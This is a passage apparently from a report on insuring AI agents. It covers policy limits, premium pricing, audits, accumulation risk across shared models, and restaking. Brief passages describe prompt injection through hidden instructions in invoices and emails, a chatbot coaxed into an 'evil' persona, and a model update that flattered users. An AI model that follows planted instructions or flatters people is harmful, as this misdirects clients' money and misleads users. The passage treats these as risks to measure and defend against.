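Suppose an agent pays invoices for several hundred client firms, and a fault sends $30 million of their money to accounts from which nobody can recover it. The clients sue the operator and win. The operator's policy has a deductible of $500,000 and a limit of $10 million, both per event and per year.

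| Circumstances | Insurer pays | Left for the operator to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers this kind of loss in full | $10 million | $20 million |
| The insurer has already paid $4 million on other claims that year | $6 million | $24 million |
| A $1 million sublimit applies to misdirected payments | $1 million | $29 million |
| An exclusion applies | $0 | $30 million |

The deductible doesn't affect these figures, because what remained of the loss after even a $5 million deductible would still exceed the limit. Legal fees can matter more, because many professional and cyber policies count the cost of defending a claim toward the limit. If the lawyers cost $2 million, only $8 million of the coverage is left for the clients. If the operator has only $3 million in assets, it can't pay the $20 million in the first row, and the clients are left $17 million short.

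Large firms get more cover by stacking policies from several insurers in a tower. If an operator with a $500,000 deductible loses $30 million and has three layers of $10 million each, the first two insurers would each pay $10 million and the third would pay $9.5 million. But if the second insurer has excluded AI losses, the operator must pay that $10 million itself. The third insurer may then refuse to pay too, which would raise the operator's share to $20 million. In *Qualcomm v. Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's* (2008), a California appeals court let an upper insurer refuse because the insurer below it had settled for less than its full limit.

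The number of events a policy counts can affect the payout as much as the size of the loss. Suppose an agent makes 400 wrong payments of $20,000 each, and the deductible is $25,000 per event. The insurer owes nothing if each payment is a separate event, but $7,975,000 if they all count as one. Aggregation clauses define which losses count as one event, often with phrases such as "related errors". Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies should name the shared cause that groups losses into one event, such as a single bad dataset.

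They also recommend excluding losses that originate in the underlying model, including outages and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), because one defect could affect many policyholders at once. This exclusion could remove much of what an operator wants to insure. For example, if a payments agent invents an account number, the error probably originated in the model, so the exclusion would probably apply.

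To prove the cause, an insurer's claims adjuster might have to rerun the same prompt on the model without the developer's software around it, then check the developer's instructions and training data. Trout and colleagues accept that the exclusion is effectively unenforceable without good logs. In the US, the insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing logs could help the operator, unless the policy makes keeping logs a condition of cover.

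### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for the price of a policy:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them. Some of his co-authors work for insurers and brokers. The figures below, for an agent that handles payments, are invented because the paper gives no values for the terms.

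| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average amount the insurer pays for each failure | $50,000 |
| Probability | Chance of a failure in each run | 1 in 100,000 |
| Exposure | Runs per year | 200,000 |
| System | Adjustment for the agent's design and safeguards | 0.8 |
| Sector | Adjustment for the industry | 1.5 |
| Accumulation | Adjustment for failures that strike many policyholders at once | 1.2 |
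| Profit margin | Share of the premium the insurer keeps as profit | 10% |

The first three terms give two failures a year and a basic expected loss of $100,000. The three adjustments raise this to $144,000, and dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of $160,000.

Insurers can estimate severity from past incidents and the cost of similar human mistakes, and probability from tests. They usually measure exposure by a firm's revenue or headcount. Trout and colleagues prefer a direct measure of use, such as the number of requests sent to the model, because two firms of the same size can use agents very differently.

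The system term lowers the premium for agents with better safeguards. For example, some defences against hidden malicious instructions only try to recognise them, while a design called CaMeL separates the agent's commands from the data it reads, which guarantees protection against some attacks. The sector term reflects the cost of errors in different industries. An agent's mistake in financial services can lead to regulatory action and lawsuits, while the same agent managing a shop's stock would do less harm.

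The average severity has to include rare, very large payments. A one-in-200 chance each year of paying the full $10 million limit adds $50,000 to the expected loss, which is half of the $100,000 in the example.

The formula has no term for brokers' commissions, claims staff or audits. If those take 30% of the premium, the denominator falls to 0.6 and the price rises to $240,000. The formula can also count safeguards twice. A failure rate from testing the finished agent already reflects its safeguards, so an insurer that multiplies that rate by 0.8 for the same safeguards would charge too little.

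The accumulation term is harder to fix. It multiplies everything else, so an operator that halves its own failure rate also halves its charge for shared failures, even though a defect in the underlying model would harm it just as much. Xu and colleagues' method adds a separate charge for the worst cases, which suits this kind of risk better.

### What existing policies cover

Most insurance for agents' mistakes is silent cover, under policies that neither mention AI losses nor include them in the price. Trout and colleagues estimated that silent cover made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk in March 2026. This estimate can only be rough, since many insurers don't ask their customers about AI.

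Silent cover is cheap for the operator, but nobody knows whether it will pay until a claim arrives. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that if an AI failure at a logistics platform disrupts a supply chain, either a cyber or a property policy might cover the lost business. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, describes a September report from the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that sets out four scenarios:

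- a payment fraud that uses a deepfake
- an AI-related data breach
- a faulty output that causes someone else a loss
- an outage at a major AI provider

The AXA XL report states that each scenario involves different policies, but not which ones.

General liability insurers have started to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025). CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from separate product liability policies (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025).

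Insurers can choose whether to use the forms, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, and many seem to want them. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin says state regulators are getting more requests for permission to use them. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

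The standard definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create "content or responses", such as text and code. An agent built on a language model fits that definition even if it causes harm by acting rather than by writing. If a warehouse agent directs a forklift into a customer's van, the exclusion would probably apply.

The exclusions change little for many of the losses in earlier sections, though, because general liability policies mainly cover physical harm and libel. They don't normally cover purely financial losses, such as $1,000 sent to the wrong account, and the standard US form does not treat electronic data as tangible property. The operator of a coding or payments agent therefore has more reason to read its cyber and professional liability policies.

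Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how existing policy wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Reuters interviews with executives and analysts, published in Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The report found that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies. QBE still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI sets it off.

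The difficult cases, like the PocketOS deletion, have no attacker. For example, an agent given access to a company's network to repair security flaws might exploit one of them and expose customers' data. Claims Journal reports that when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat that as a non-cyber event. Some are also discussing exclusions for a failure of one model that affects many firms. In September, Beazley added a "clarifying endorsement" to its cyber policy. Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) presents it as reassurance about AI-related attacks, which would not by itself settle whether the policy covers a loss without an attack.

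The law firm Fenwick compares this to "silent cyber". Insurers once covered hacking losses by accident under their existing policies, then excluded them and sold separate cyber insurance. AI may follow the same path, but an operator would have no cover for AI losses if its policy renewed with the new exclusions before it could buy separate AI insurance.

### Policies written for agents

Armilla AI, a Canadian firm, arranges AI liability policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's. *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer* describes a policy that pays legal costs and liabilities from AI failures. In January 2026, Armilla raised the coverage limit to $25 million per organisation and added wider cover for agents, including claims over wrong decisions and improper use of tools (Armilla AI, 2026). Each policy comes with an independent certification of the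 AI system.

Armilla calls this "all risks" cover, but every item on its published list concerns claims by other people, damage to their property, or action by regulators. A firm whose agent deleted the firm's own database, as PocketOS's did, would need other cover for its own losses.

Cowbell, a US cyber insurer, announced a policy for small and medium-sized firms in November 2026 that covers both. It goes on sale on 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the trigger is an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. No attacker is necessary. The policy may cover:

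- money the firm can't recover after a manipulated or unapproved payment
- charges that build up when an agent gets stuck in a loop
- the cost of investigating and containing the failure
- AI charges run up by someone who has stolen the firm's credentials

*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) gives Cowbell's example of a bookkeeping agent that files clients' tax returns with outdated rates. The clients face penalties and sue the bookkeeper. Their loss is purely financial, but Cowbell's announcement lists liability claims for discrimination, infringement, bodily injury and property damage. The example implies that the policy would pay, but a bookkeeper should check the wording before relying on that.

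Cowbell did not announce a limit for this policy. In April, Cowbell (2026) launched *Prime One*, a cyber policy for firms with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion. It has explicit AI cover and a maximum limit of $10 million. Both policies are "non-admitted", which means state regulators haven't approved their wording or prices, and state guarantee funds generally won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

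AIUC combines insurance with a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and audits against that standard. Fortune (2025) described the plan at the company's launch, and Reinsurance News quotes AIUC as saying that the cost and availability of cover depend on the audit results. In February 2026, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced a policy based on this certification. *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* repeats the company's description of it as the first policy specifically for AI agents, although Armilla had added cover for agent failures to its policy the month before.

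Munich Re's aiSure backs a developer's promise that a model will perform to an agreed standard, such as catching 95% of fraudulent payments. If the model falls short, Munich Re covers what the developer owes its customer. This works well for a narrow task with a measurable result, but such a promise is harder to write for an agent that does many different things. A newer firm, Harbor, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

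According to Trout and colleagues, the highest limits on standalone AI policies are $50 million. The following table compares three limits with four losses from this and earlier sections, ignoring deductibles and assuming the policy applies.

| Loss | Uncovered with a $10 million limit | With $25 million | With $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million owed to a bookkeeping client | $0 | $0 | $0 |
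| $30 million in misdirected payments | $20 million | $5 million | $0 |
| $150 million, if 15,000 job applicants each won $10,000 | $140 million | $125 million | $100 million |
| $400 million lost by a trading firm | $390 million | $375 million | $350 million |

The available limits are therefore adequate for many ordinary failures at small firms, but not for the largest losses at big ones. Trout and colleagues estimate that the biggest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much coverage. They think towers worth billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards, but they would gain from such a market. A published maximum also doesn't mean that a typical operator can buy that much coverage at a price it would accept.

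### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Insurers face two problems that the premium formula doesn't solve: adverse selection, where the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy, and moral hazard, where customers take less care once insured because the insurer will pay.

Suppose half of all operators are careful, with expected claims of $20,000 each a year, and the other half are careless, with expected claims of $100,000 each. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least $60,000 to break even. If careful operators will pay no more than $30,000, they leave, and the price rises to $100,000 to cover the careless ones who remain. The careful operators end up uninsured, even though they would have bought insurance at a price that reflected their own risk.

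To avoid this, the insurer has to find out how risky each agent is. A questionnaire helps a little, but applicants can misunderstand it or lie. Trout and colleagues propose audits and several technical tests, including "chaos testing", in which testers deliberately corrupt one agent's output to see whether the error spreads to others. They suggest repeating the tests about every quarter and the full audit every year, because agents change quickly. An operator that failed part of an audit would have time to fix the problem before a second round. After that, the insurer could raise the operator's premium or refuse to renew.

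They also suggest asking whether the operator's staff know basic precautions such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An agent that reads emailed invoices, sees clients' bank details and sends payments has all three. An attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice, and the agent might follow it. An underwriter could charge more or ask the operator to have a person approve each payment.

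Cowbell's approach is broadly similar. Bacudo reports that Cowbell rates applicants on how well they can observe their AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them.

An audit is useful only if the auditor has a reason to be strict. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses its auditor from firms AIUC has accredited, and it also chooses which agent to certify, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent". A vendor could certify a simple support agent and let customers assume the certificate covers its payments agent too.

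Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. That reply is more reassuring if AIUC itself bears much of the loss. Many specialist firms arrange policies backed by other insurers' capital. After a bad year, such a firm loses commission and may lose its insurers' backing, but those insurers pay most of the claims. A buyer should ask who pays the claims and check that the certificate names the agent, model version and tools the buyer plans to use.

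Discounts for safeguards can reduce moral hazard as well as adverse selection. In the worked premium, an operator without the safeguards would have a system term of 1 instead of 0.8, and so would pay $200,000 instead of $160,000. If the safeguards cost $25,000 a year, the $40,000 saving makes them worthwhile. At a flat price, an insured operator would save only the deductibles on the few failures that the safeguards prevent, and might not install them.

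Discounts in other kinds of insurance have been substantial. Trout and colleagues cite premium reductions of up to 25% in cyber insurance for good security, and premium differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance based on engineers' reports. But insurers can reward only the precautions they can check. An operator could install a filter for the audit and switch it off a week later because it slows the agent down.

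Usage data can reveal this. Model providers and cloud companies already know which model version a customer runs, whether its filters are on, and how often its agents make payments or change other systems. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get such data from the providers, much as some car insurers track how people drive. Insurers could also use the data to keep the price in line with the risk. AIUC's partners typically see a sharp change in AI use when a company moves from a trial to full operation. If the operator in the worked example went from 200,000 runs a year to a million, its expected claims would rise fivefold, and a fixed premium of $160,000 would be far too low.

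Operators may resist sharing this data, since it could expose trade secrets or give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim. Providers also have little reason to share records that might show their own model was at fault. An insurer can offer a lower premium in exchange for access, but it can't assume that an operator who refuses is hiding something.

### Has cyber insurance reduced losses?

Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether these tools work, because it covers a fast-changing technology and its insurers also began with questionnaires and little data. Trout and colleagues argue that the better cyber insurers reduce losses. Their main evidence is the loss ratio, the share of premiums an insurer spends on claims and legal defence. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points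 in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They take this as a sign that careful selection of customers and security advice helped.

The gap between the best quarter of insurers and the rest is weak evidence, because that quarter is selected for its low loss ratios and would do better even if luck were the only difference. A few large ransomware claims can sharply raise one insurer's loss ratio in a year when another insurer has none, and this effect grows as attacks become more common. A loss ratio also falls when an insurer raises its prices, even if it prevents no attacks. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers had the lowest ratios every year. However, Trout and colleagues note that Beazley and Corvus, two specialists that provide security services with their policies, report similarly low ratios.

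A survey of German businesses measures harm more directly. Losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Insurance may have helped, but firms that buy it may already care more about security, and insurers turn away some of the worst applicants. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow similar firms with and without insurance.

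Many scholars doubt that cyber insurers have done much to improve security. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied policies that insurers filed with US regulators. Many of the policies used flat rates, and only the more sophisticated ones took a customer's security controls into account. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), by Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

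Competition is part of the reason, because an insurer that insists on extra security can lose customers to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues think this competition delayed requirements such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Insurers gained more power to insist on it after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021 drove up prices. Agent insurers could face the same pressure, especially while they are trying to build a new market.

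Insurance can encourage crime. Some ransomware gangs search a victim's files for its insurance policy and base their demand on it. Economists call this third-party moral hazard, because the insurance changes the behaviour of someone outside the contract. Attackers could similarly choose to hijack agents whose operators have large policies.

Cyber insurance has also left most losses uncovered. In an average breach, policies covered only 28% of insured firms' losses, according to figures that Trout and colleagues cite. At that rate, the operator with the $30 million loss would recover $8.4 million, even less than the $10 million in the earlier example.

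The record may be less discouraging for accidents, where no criminal adapts to the insurance, and anaesthesia is a better comparison for those. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling insurance claims to work out safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted those practices paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues credit the claims project with much of this fall, though monitoring equipment also improved over the same period. Anaesthetists also had years to learn from each mistake, whereas an agent's operator may replace the model before the first claim is settled.

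## Failures that strike many agents at once, and stakes pledged more than once

An insurer can price each agent correctly and still be unable to pay if many agents fail together. In an earlier example, 1,000 operators shared a $3 million reserve, and each could lose $1 million. If their agents failed independently, the reserve would fall short on only about one day in 260,000. But if all 1,000 agents ran on one model and a faulty update made them all pay the wrong accounts, the losses would reach $1 billion in a day, and the reserve would cover 0.3% of that. Insurers call this accumulation risk, meaning that one cause could produce losses under many policies or stakes at once.

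### What agents have in common

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply the models behind about 80% of deployments, according to an estimate used by Trout and colleagues. A flaw in one of these models can reach every product built on it. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions. Withdrawing a widely used model can also cause trouble, because many businesses then have to switch at once to one they have tested less.

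Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found no public product that covers the combined losses of many insurers from one provider's failure. They point out that a hurricane has a visible external trigger and a severity that insurers can measure, while a change in a model's behaviour may have neither.

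Agents also share cloud services and tools. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Insurers have modelled cloud outages for years, and an outage stops most agents from acting. A flaw in a shared tool can be worse because the agents keep working. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Trout and colleagues note that researchers, not criminals, discovered most of the documented flaws of this kind. But the malicious OpenClaw add-ons described earlier compromised more than 9,000 installations, so criminals have already reached many agents through one marketplace.

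A single attack might work on nearly all agents, whoever supplies the model. For example, an email could carry a hidden instruction that makes an agent forward the email to other agents, which then do the same. Researchers have demonstrated such self-spreading instructions, but Trout and colleagues know of none that has lasted or caused a major loss. Developers replace much of the technology every few months, which gives an attacker less time to use each flaw.

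Agents can also trigger failures in each other without an attacker. In early 2023, people coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. That loop did little damage, but trading agents that all sell when a price falls could push the price down further and cause more selling. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

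A court ruling could raise losses even if every agent worked as before. If an appeals court held that operators owe strangers for purely financial harm, thousands of operators could face claims their insurers had not priced. Occurrence policies make this worse, because a new ruling can apply to harm from years when premiums reflected the old law. Trout and colleagues blame unexpected changes in legal doctrine for part of the near-collapse of US liability insurance in the 1980s.

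### The CrowdStrike outage

No failure of AI agents has yet caused losses on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty software update that grounded planes and closed businesses. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected Windows devices (Willard, 2024, *CrowdStrike outage insured losses to range from $540m to $1.08bn, says Parametrix*).

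Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the direct loss from the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them, at an average of about $43 million each, but airlines lost an average of $143 million and manufacturers $6 million. An insurer covering many airlines would therefore have needed far more money than one covering the same number of manufacturers.

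Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected cyber policies to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss because of large deductibles and low limits. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also pointed to the outage's short duration and the fact that no attacker had caused it.

CyberCube, a cyber risk modelling firm, estimated worldwide insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $400 million to $1.5 billion, or about 3% to 10% of a year's cyber premiums. In its model, a loss of that size can be expected every two to six years. The model's one-in-200-year scenarios reach 234% of premiums, or about $35 billion. A year after the outage, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* described the financial effect on insurers as negligible. Insurers were little affected because their customers bore most of the loss.

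The CrowdStrike outage gives a rough idea of how large a shared failure can be, but it is a poor model for a fault in an agent. A computer that won't start is obvious within minutes, while an agent that has begun to misread invoices may keep paying them for days. One outage also doesn't show how often such failures happen. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there are no historical losses to estimate how strongly AI failures cluster from, so insurers have to use cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents instead.

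### Why a larger pool does not help

Xu and colleagues use a simple model of a common shock. Each policy's yearly loss is

Y = (1 − Z) × Y_ordinary + Z × Y_shock

Z is 1 in a shock year, which has probability q, and 0 in any other year. Every policy has the same Z in the same year. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

q(1 − q) × (m_shock − m_ordinary)²

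where m_shock and m_ordinary are the mean losses per policy in the two kinds of year. The variance starts with two parts. One comes from differences in luck between policies, and it shrinks towards zero as the insurer adds more of them. The other comes from whether the year brings a shock. Since that is the same for everyone, adding policies doesn't reduce it.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, a 1% chance of a shock each year, and mean losses of $100,000 per policy in a shock year and $500 in an ordinary one. The expected loss is $1,495 per policy, or about $1.5 million a year in total. The formula gives a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about $9,900 per policy, or $9.9 million for the portfolio. If each policy instead had a separate 1% chance of losing $100,000, the expected loss would be the same but the portfolio's standard deviation would be only $313,000.

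The insurer loses about $500,000 in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. If it adds a 50% loading to the expected loss, it collects $2.24 million a year and keeps about $1.74 million of that in an ordinary year. Ignoring expenses and investment income, it needs 56 ordinary years to save enough for one $100 million shock, and there is a 43% chance that a shock comes first. Selling 10,000 policies instead of 1,000 doesn't help, because the shock would then cost $1 billion.

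The insurer could hold the $100 million from the start. At the 4% net annual cost of locked capital used earlier, this would cost $4,000 per policy, more than twice the expected loss. Leung and colleagues similarly conclude that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the largest shared loss.

Nobody knows the true value of q. Doubling it to 2% would raise the expected loss to about $2.5 million, but a shock year would still cost $100 million. An insurer can work out how much a shock would cost even if it can't estimate the chance of one, and that cost determines whether the insurer survives.

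### One deposit behind several services

Stakes can also fail together because the same money may back several promises. This practice is most developed in restaking, a system for reusing deposits on blockchains. A validator helps run a blockchain and locks up a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Restaking lets that deposit also secure other services, such as a data store, and each service pays for the protection. A new service then doesn't have to attract its own deposits.

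Suppose a validator secures three services with the same $2 million deposit and could steal $1 million from each. The deposit is twice what the validator could steal from any one service, so each service looks safe on its own. But the validator could rob all three, gaining $3 million and losing only the $2 million deposit.

Durvasula and Roughgarden (2025), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, worked out when reuse is safe. In their model, a group of validators can attack a set of services if it meets two conditions:

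- For every service in the set, the group holds at least the fraction of the stake needed to corrupt it, such as a third.
- The total profit from the attack is greater than the group's total stake, all of which it loses.

A network is secure if no group meets both conditions, but a secure network may not withstand a sudden loss of stake. Suppose an attack on a service would earn $100 and requires both of its validators. One has $1 at stake and the other has $99, so attacking together gains them nothing. If a software error then destroys the $1 stake, which is 1% of the total, the other validator can attack alone. It would gain $100 and lose its $99 stake, leaving the service with no stake at all.

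The remedy is a buffer, γ. Every group able to corrupt a set of services must have a stake at least 1 + γ times the profit from doing so. If an error then destroys a fraction ψ of all stake, the total lost, including in any attacks that follow, is less than

(1 + 1/γ) × ψ

With a 10% buffer, a sudden loss of 0.1% can lead to a total loss of at most 11 × 0.1%, or 1.1%. For a network with $1 billion at stake, this means an error that destroys $1 million can lead to a total loss of at most $11 million.

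To prove this, let D be the stake destroyed by the error, B the stake of everyone who attacks afterwards, and P their total profit. Several attacks in a row count as one large attack, because the attackers could have carried it out together.

1. The attackers made a profit, so P > B.
2. Before the error, the attackers and the validators who lost D could together have corrupted the same services. The buffer therefore guarantees that (1 + γ) × P ≤ B + D.
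3. Replacing P with the smaller B gives (1 + γ) × B < B + D, which simplifies to B < D/γ.
4. The total loss, B + D, is therefore less than (1 + 1/γ) × D.

Durvasula and Roughgarden also show that no better general bound is possible. Checking every group in a large network is impractical, but a quicker test can be used instead, though it may fail some networks that are safe. For each service, the test divides the profit from an attack by the fraction of stake the attack needs, then splits the result among the service's validators in proportion to their stakes. The network passes if no validator's total across all services, increased by the buffer, exceeds its stake.

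The 1.1% bound applies to the whole network, so one small service could still lose all its protection. To get its own bound, a service has to rely only on validators that serve nobody outside its group and assume that all the others could disappear.

### What carries over to agents

The theorem is about attacks made for profit, so the buffer does nothing to prevent accidents. An accident counts only as the initial loss of stake, and the theorem's bound on total losses is useful only if that initial loss is small. With a 10% buffer, the bound reaches 100% of the stake once an error destroys 9.1% of it. If agents that share an AI model hold 30% of all stake and lose it together, the buffer must exceed 43% for the theorem to guarantee anything.

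The result applies better to those who judge agents than to the agents themselves. Some of the protocols described earlier rely on validators who put up stakes and check an agent's work. If a software error slashed the stakes of some validators, the rest might find it profitable to approve false claims, which is the kind of attack in the model.

For agents, the lesson is to add up every promise a stake backs. In the bill-paying example, a $40,000 stake deterred an operator from stealing $10,000 from a client who had a 25% chance of catching it. Suppose the operator pledges the same $40,000 to five clients and steals $10,000 from each. If each client has an independent 25% chance of catching it, there is a 76% chance that at least one does. The operator gains $50,000 from the thefts and loses an average of about $30,500 of its stake.

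A shared stake of about $65,600 would deter all five thefts, while five separate stakes of $40,000 would total $200,000. If one investigation would uncover either every theft or none, the shared stake must also be $200,000. Sharing can therefore save capital for deterrence, but it saves nothing when all the clients need compensation at once. If a model defect costs each of the five clients $200,000, a shared $200,000 stake pays each of them $40,000.

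### Does restaking back agents yet?

EigenLayer, the largest restaking protocol, has mostly stopped letting services share the same slashable money. In its first design, any service could slash an operator's whole stake, and a committee could veto unfair penalties, according to CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained* (2026). Slashing went live in April 2025 under different rules. An operator now divides its stake into portions, each slashable by only one service, as EigenCloud's *Unique Stake* explains. An operator with 100 ether might allocate 85 among several services and leave 15 unallocated.

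One double pledge remains, because Ethereum itself can slash the same ether. Sigma Prime, a blockchain security firm, gives the example of a 32-ether deposit from which a service slashes half and Ethereum then slashes 16. The depositor keeps 8 ether because the penalties overlap on 8 ether, so someone counting on both penalties would collect less than the sum of the two.

EigenLayer originally destroyed slashed money, which deters cheating but compensates nobody. Services can now pay it out instead, and Eigen Labs' *Redistribution is Live on Mainnet Now* names insurance as a possible use. In a 2026 post for EigenCloud, founder Sreeram Kannan proposed using slashing to hold AI agents to their commitments. His first example was Sovra, an AI cartoonist that sells product placements, rather than an agent that controls clients' money.

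There is little sign that restaked deposits pay for agents' losses yet. The launch partners announced in EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* ran blockchain infrastructure. Staking Rewards' *Evaluating Opportunities & Risks of AI Agents in On-Chain Yield Generation* likens EigenLayer's agent plan to deposit insurance, but notes that EigenLayer's public documents don't define the slashing rules for agents. Symbiotic, a rival protocol, uses shared stakes to back a service that checks agents' computations, which is different from covering their losses.

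Restaking held $6.81 billion on 25 November 2026, by CoinLab's count, so in principle it could provide plenty of capital for agents. But depositors need a reason to accept the extra risk, and Maldonado (2026) reports in *Restaking después de la fiebre* that restaking earns very little in fees. Most of the restaked capital is also in ether or tokens tied to it, so a fall in the price of ether would shrink many stakes on the same day.

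### Limiting the total loss

Insurers currently control accumulation risk mainly with exclusions and low limits. In the 1,000-policy example, excluding the shock would cut expected claims by about two-thirds and remove the threat of insolvency, but the policyholders would bear the $100 million loss. A less drastic option is an aggregate limit, such as $10 million for all claims from one model failure. If that money were divided equally, each policyholder would recover 10% of its loss. The policy would have to specify how to divide it. Paying claims in order of arrival would leave nothing for the last to file, while paying equal shares would delay full payment until the insurer knew the total.

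To set such a limit sensibly, the insurer has to know what its customers have in common. Suppose each of the 1,000 policies could cost it $100,000. If 450 customers use the same model provider and 700 use the same payments tool, an insurer that counted only model providers would put its largest shared loss at $45 million, but a failure of the payments tool could cost it $70 million. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks these dependencies across the market. Operators may not know their own dependencies either, since a vendor can change the model inside its product without telling them.

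An insurer that does know can spread its policies across providers. The table below uses the same mean losses as before and three equal groups of customers. In the last row, a flaw common to all three providers accounts for a fifth of each provider's 1% risk.

| How large failures arise | Expected yearly loss | One-in-200-year loss | One-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each policy fails separately | $1.5 million | $2.4 million | $2.6 million |
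| All policies depend on one provider | $1.5 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Three providers fail separately | $1.5 million | $34 million | $34 million |
| Three providers share some flaws | $1.5 million | $34 million | $100 million |

Spreading policies reduces the one-in-200-year loss by two-thirds, but even a small shared weakness brings back the $100 million loss at the one-in-1,000-year level. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even between customers of different providers. Two vendors may also build on the same model, and *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that using both then does not diversify the risk from that model. The paper suggests measuring the dependence by comparing a shared model's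 predictions with those of separately trained models, keeping everything else the same.

Operators can also keep a second provider ready, as Trout and colleagues say most application developers already do. This works well for an outage, which software can detect at once, but an agent won't switch away from a model that is confidently wrong. If thousands of operators switch at the same moment, they could also overload the second provider, so Trout and colleagues want common rules for spreading the traffic.

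A circuit breaker would slow or stop a whole population of agents when their behaviour became abnormal, much as stock exchanges halt trading. The payments agent described earlier, whose only limit is a $5,000 cap on each payment, could lose $200,000 an hour. A thousand such agents with the same fault could lose $200 million in an hour, but stopping them after six minutes would limit the loss to $20 million.

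No circuit breaker exists that can stop agents across firms. Today's limits on agents' request rates mainly protect individual companies from overload. A breaker that covered everyone would also become a new shared dependency, because a false alarm could stop thousands of healthy agents and an attacker could try to trigger one. It would be safer to stop payments first and let agents continue with work they can undo. A model provider could also release each update to a few customers before the rest, so that a fault reached 10 operators instead of 1,000.

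## Legal minimums, industry pools and state backstops for the largest losses

A flaw in one widely used model could cost more than all the affected operators and their insurers can pay. Lawmakers faced a similar problem with rockets and nuclear reactors, so they made firms in both industries buy a minimum amount of insurance and decided in advance who would pay for losses above it.

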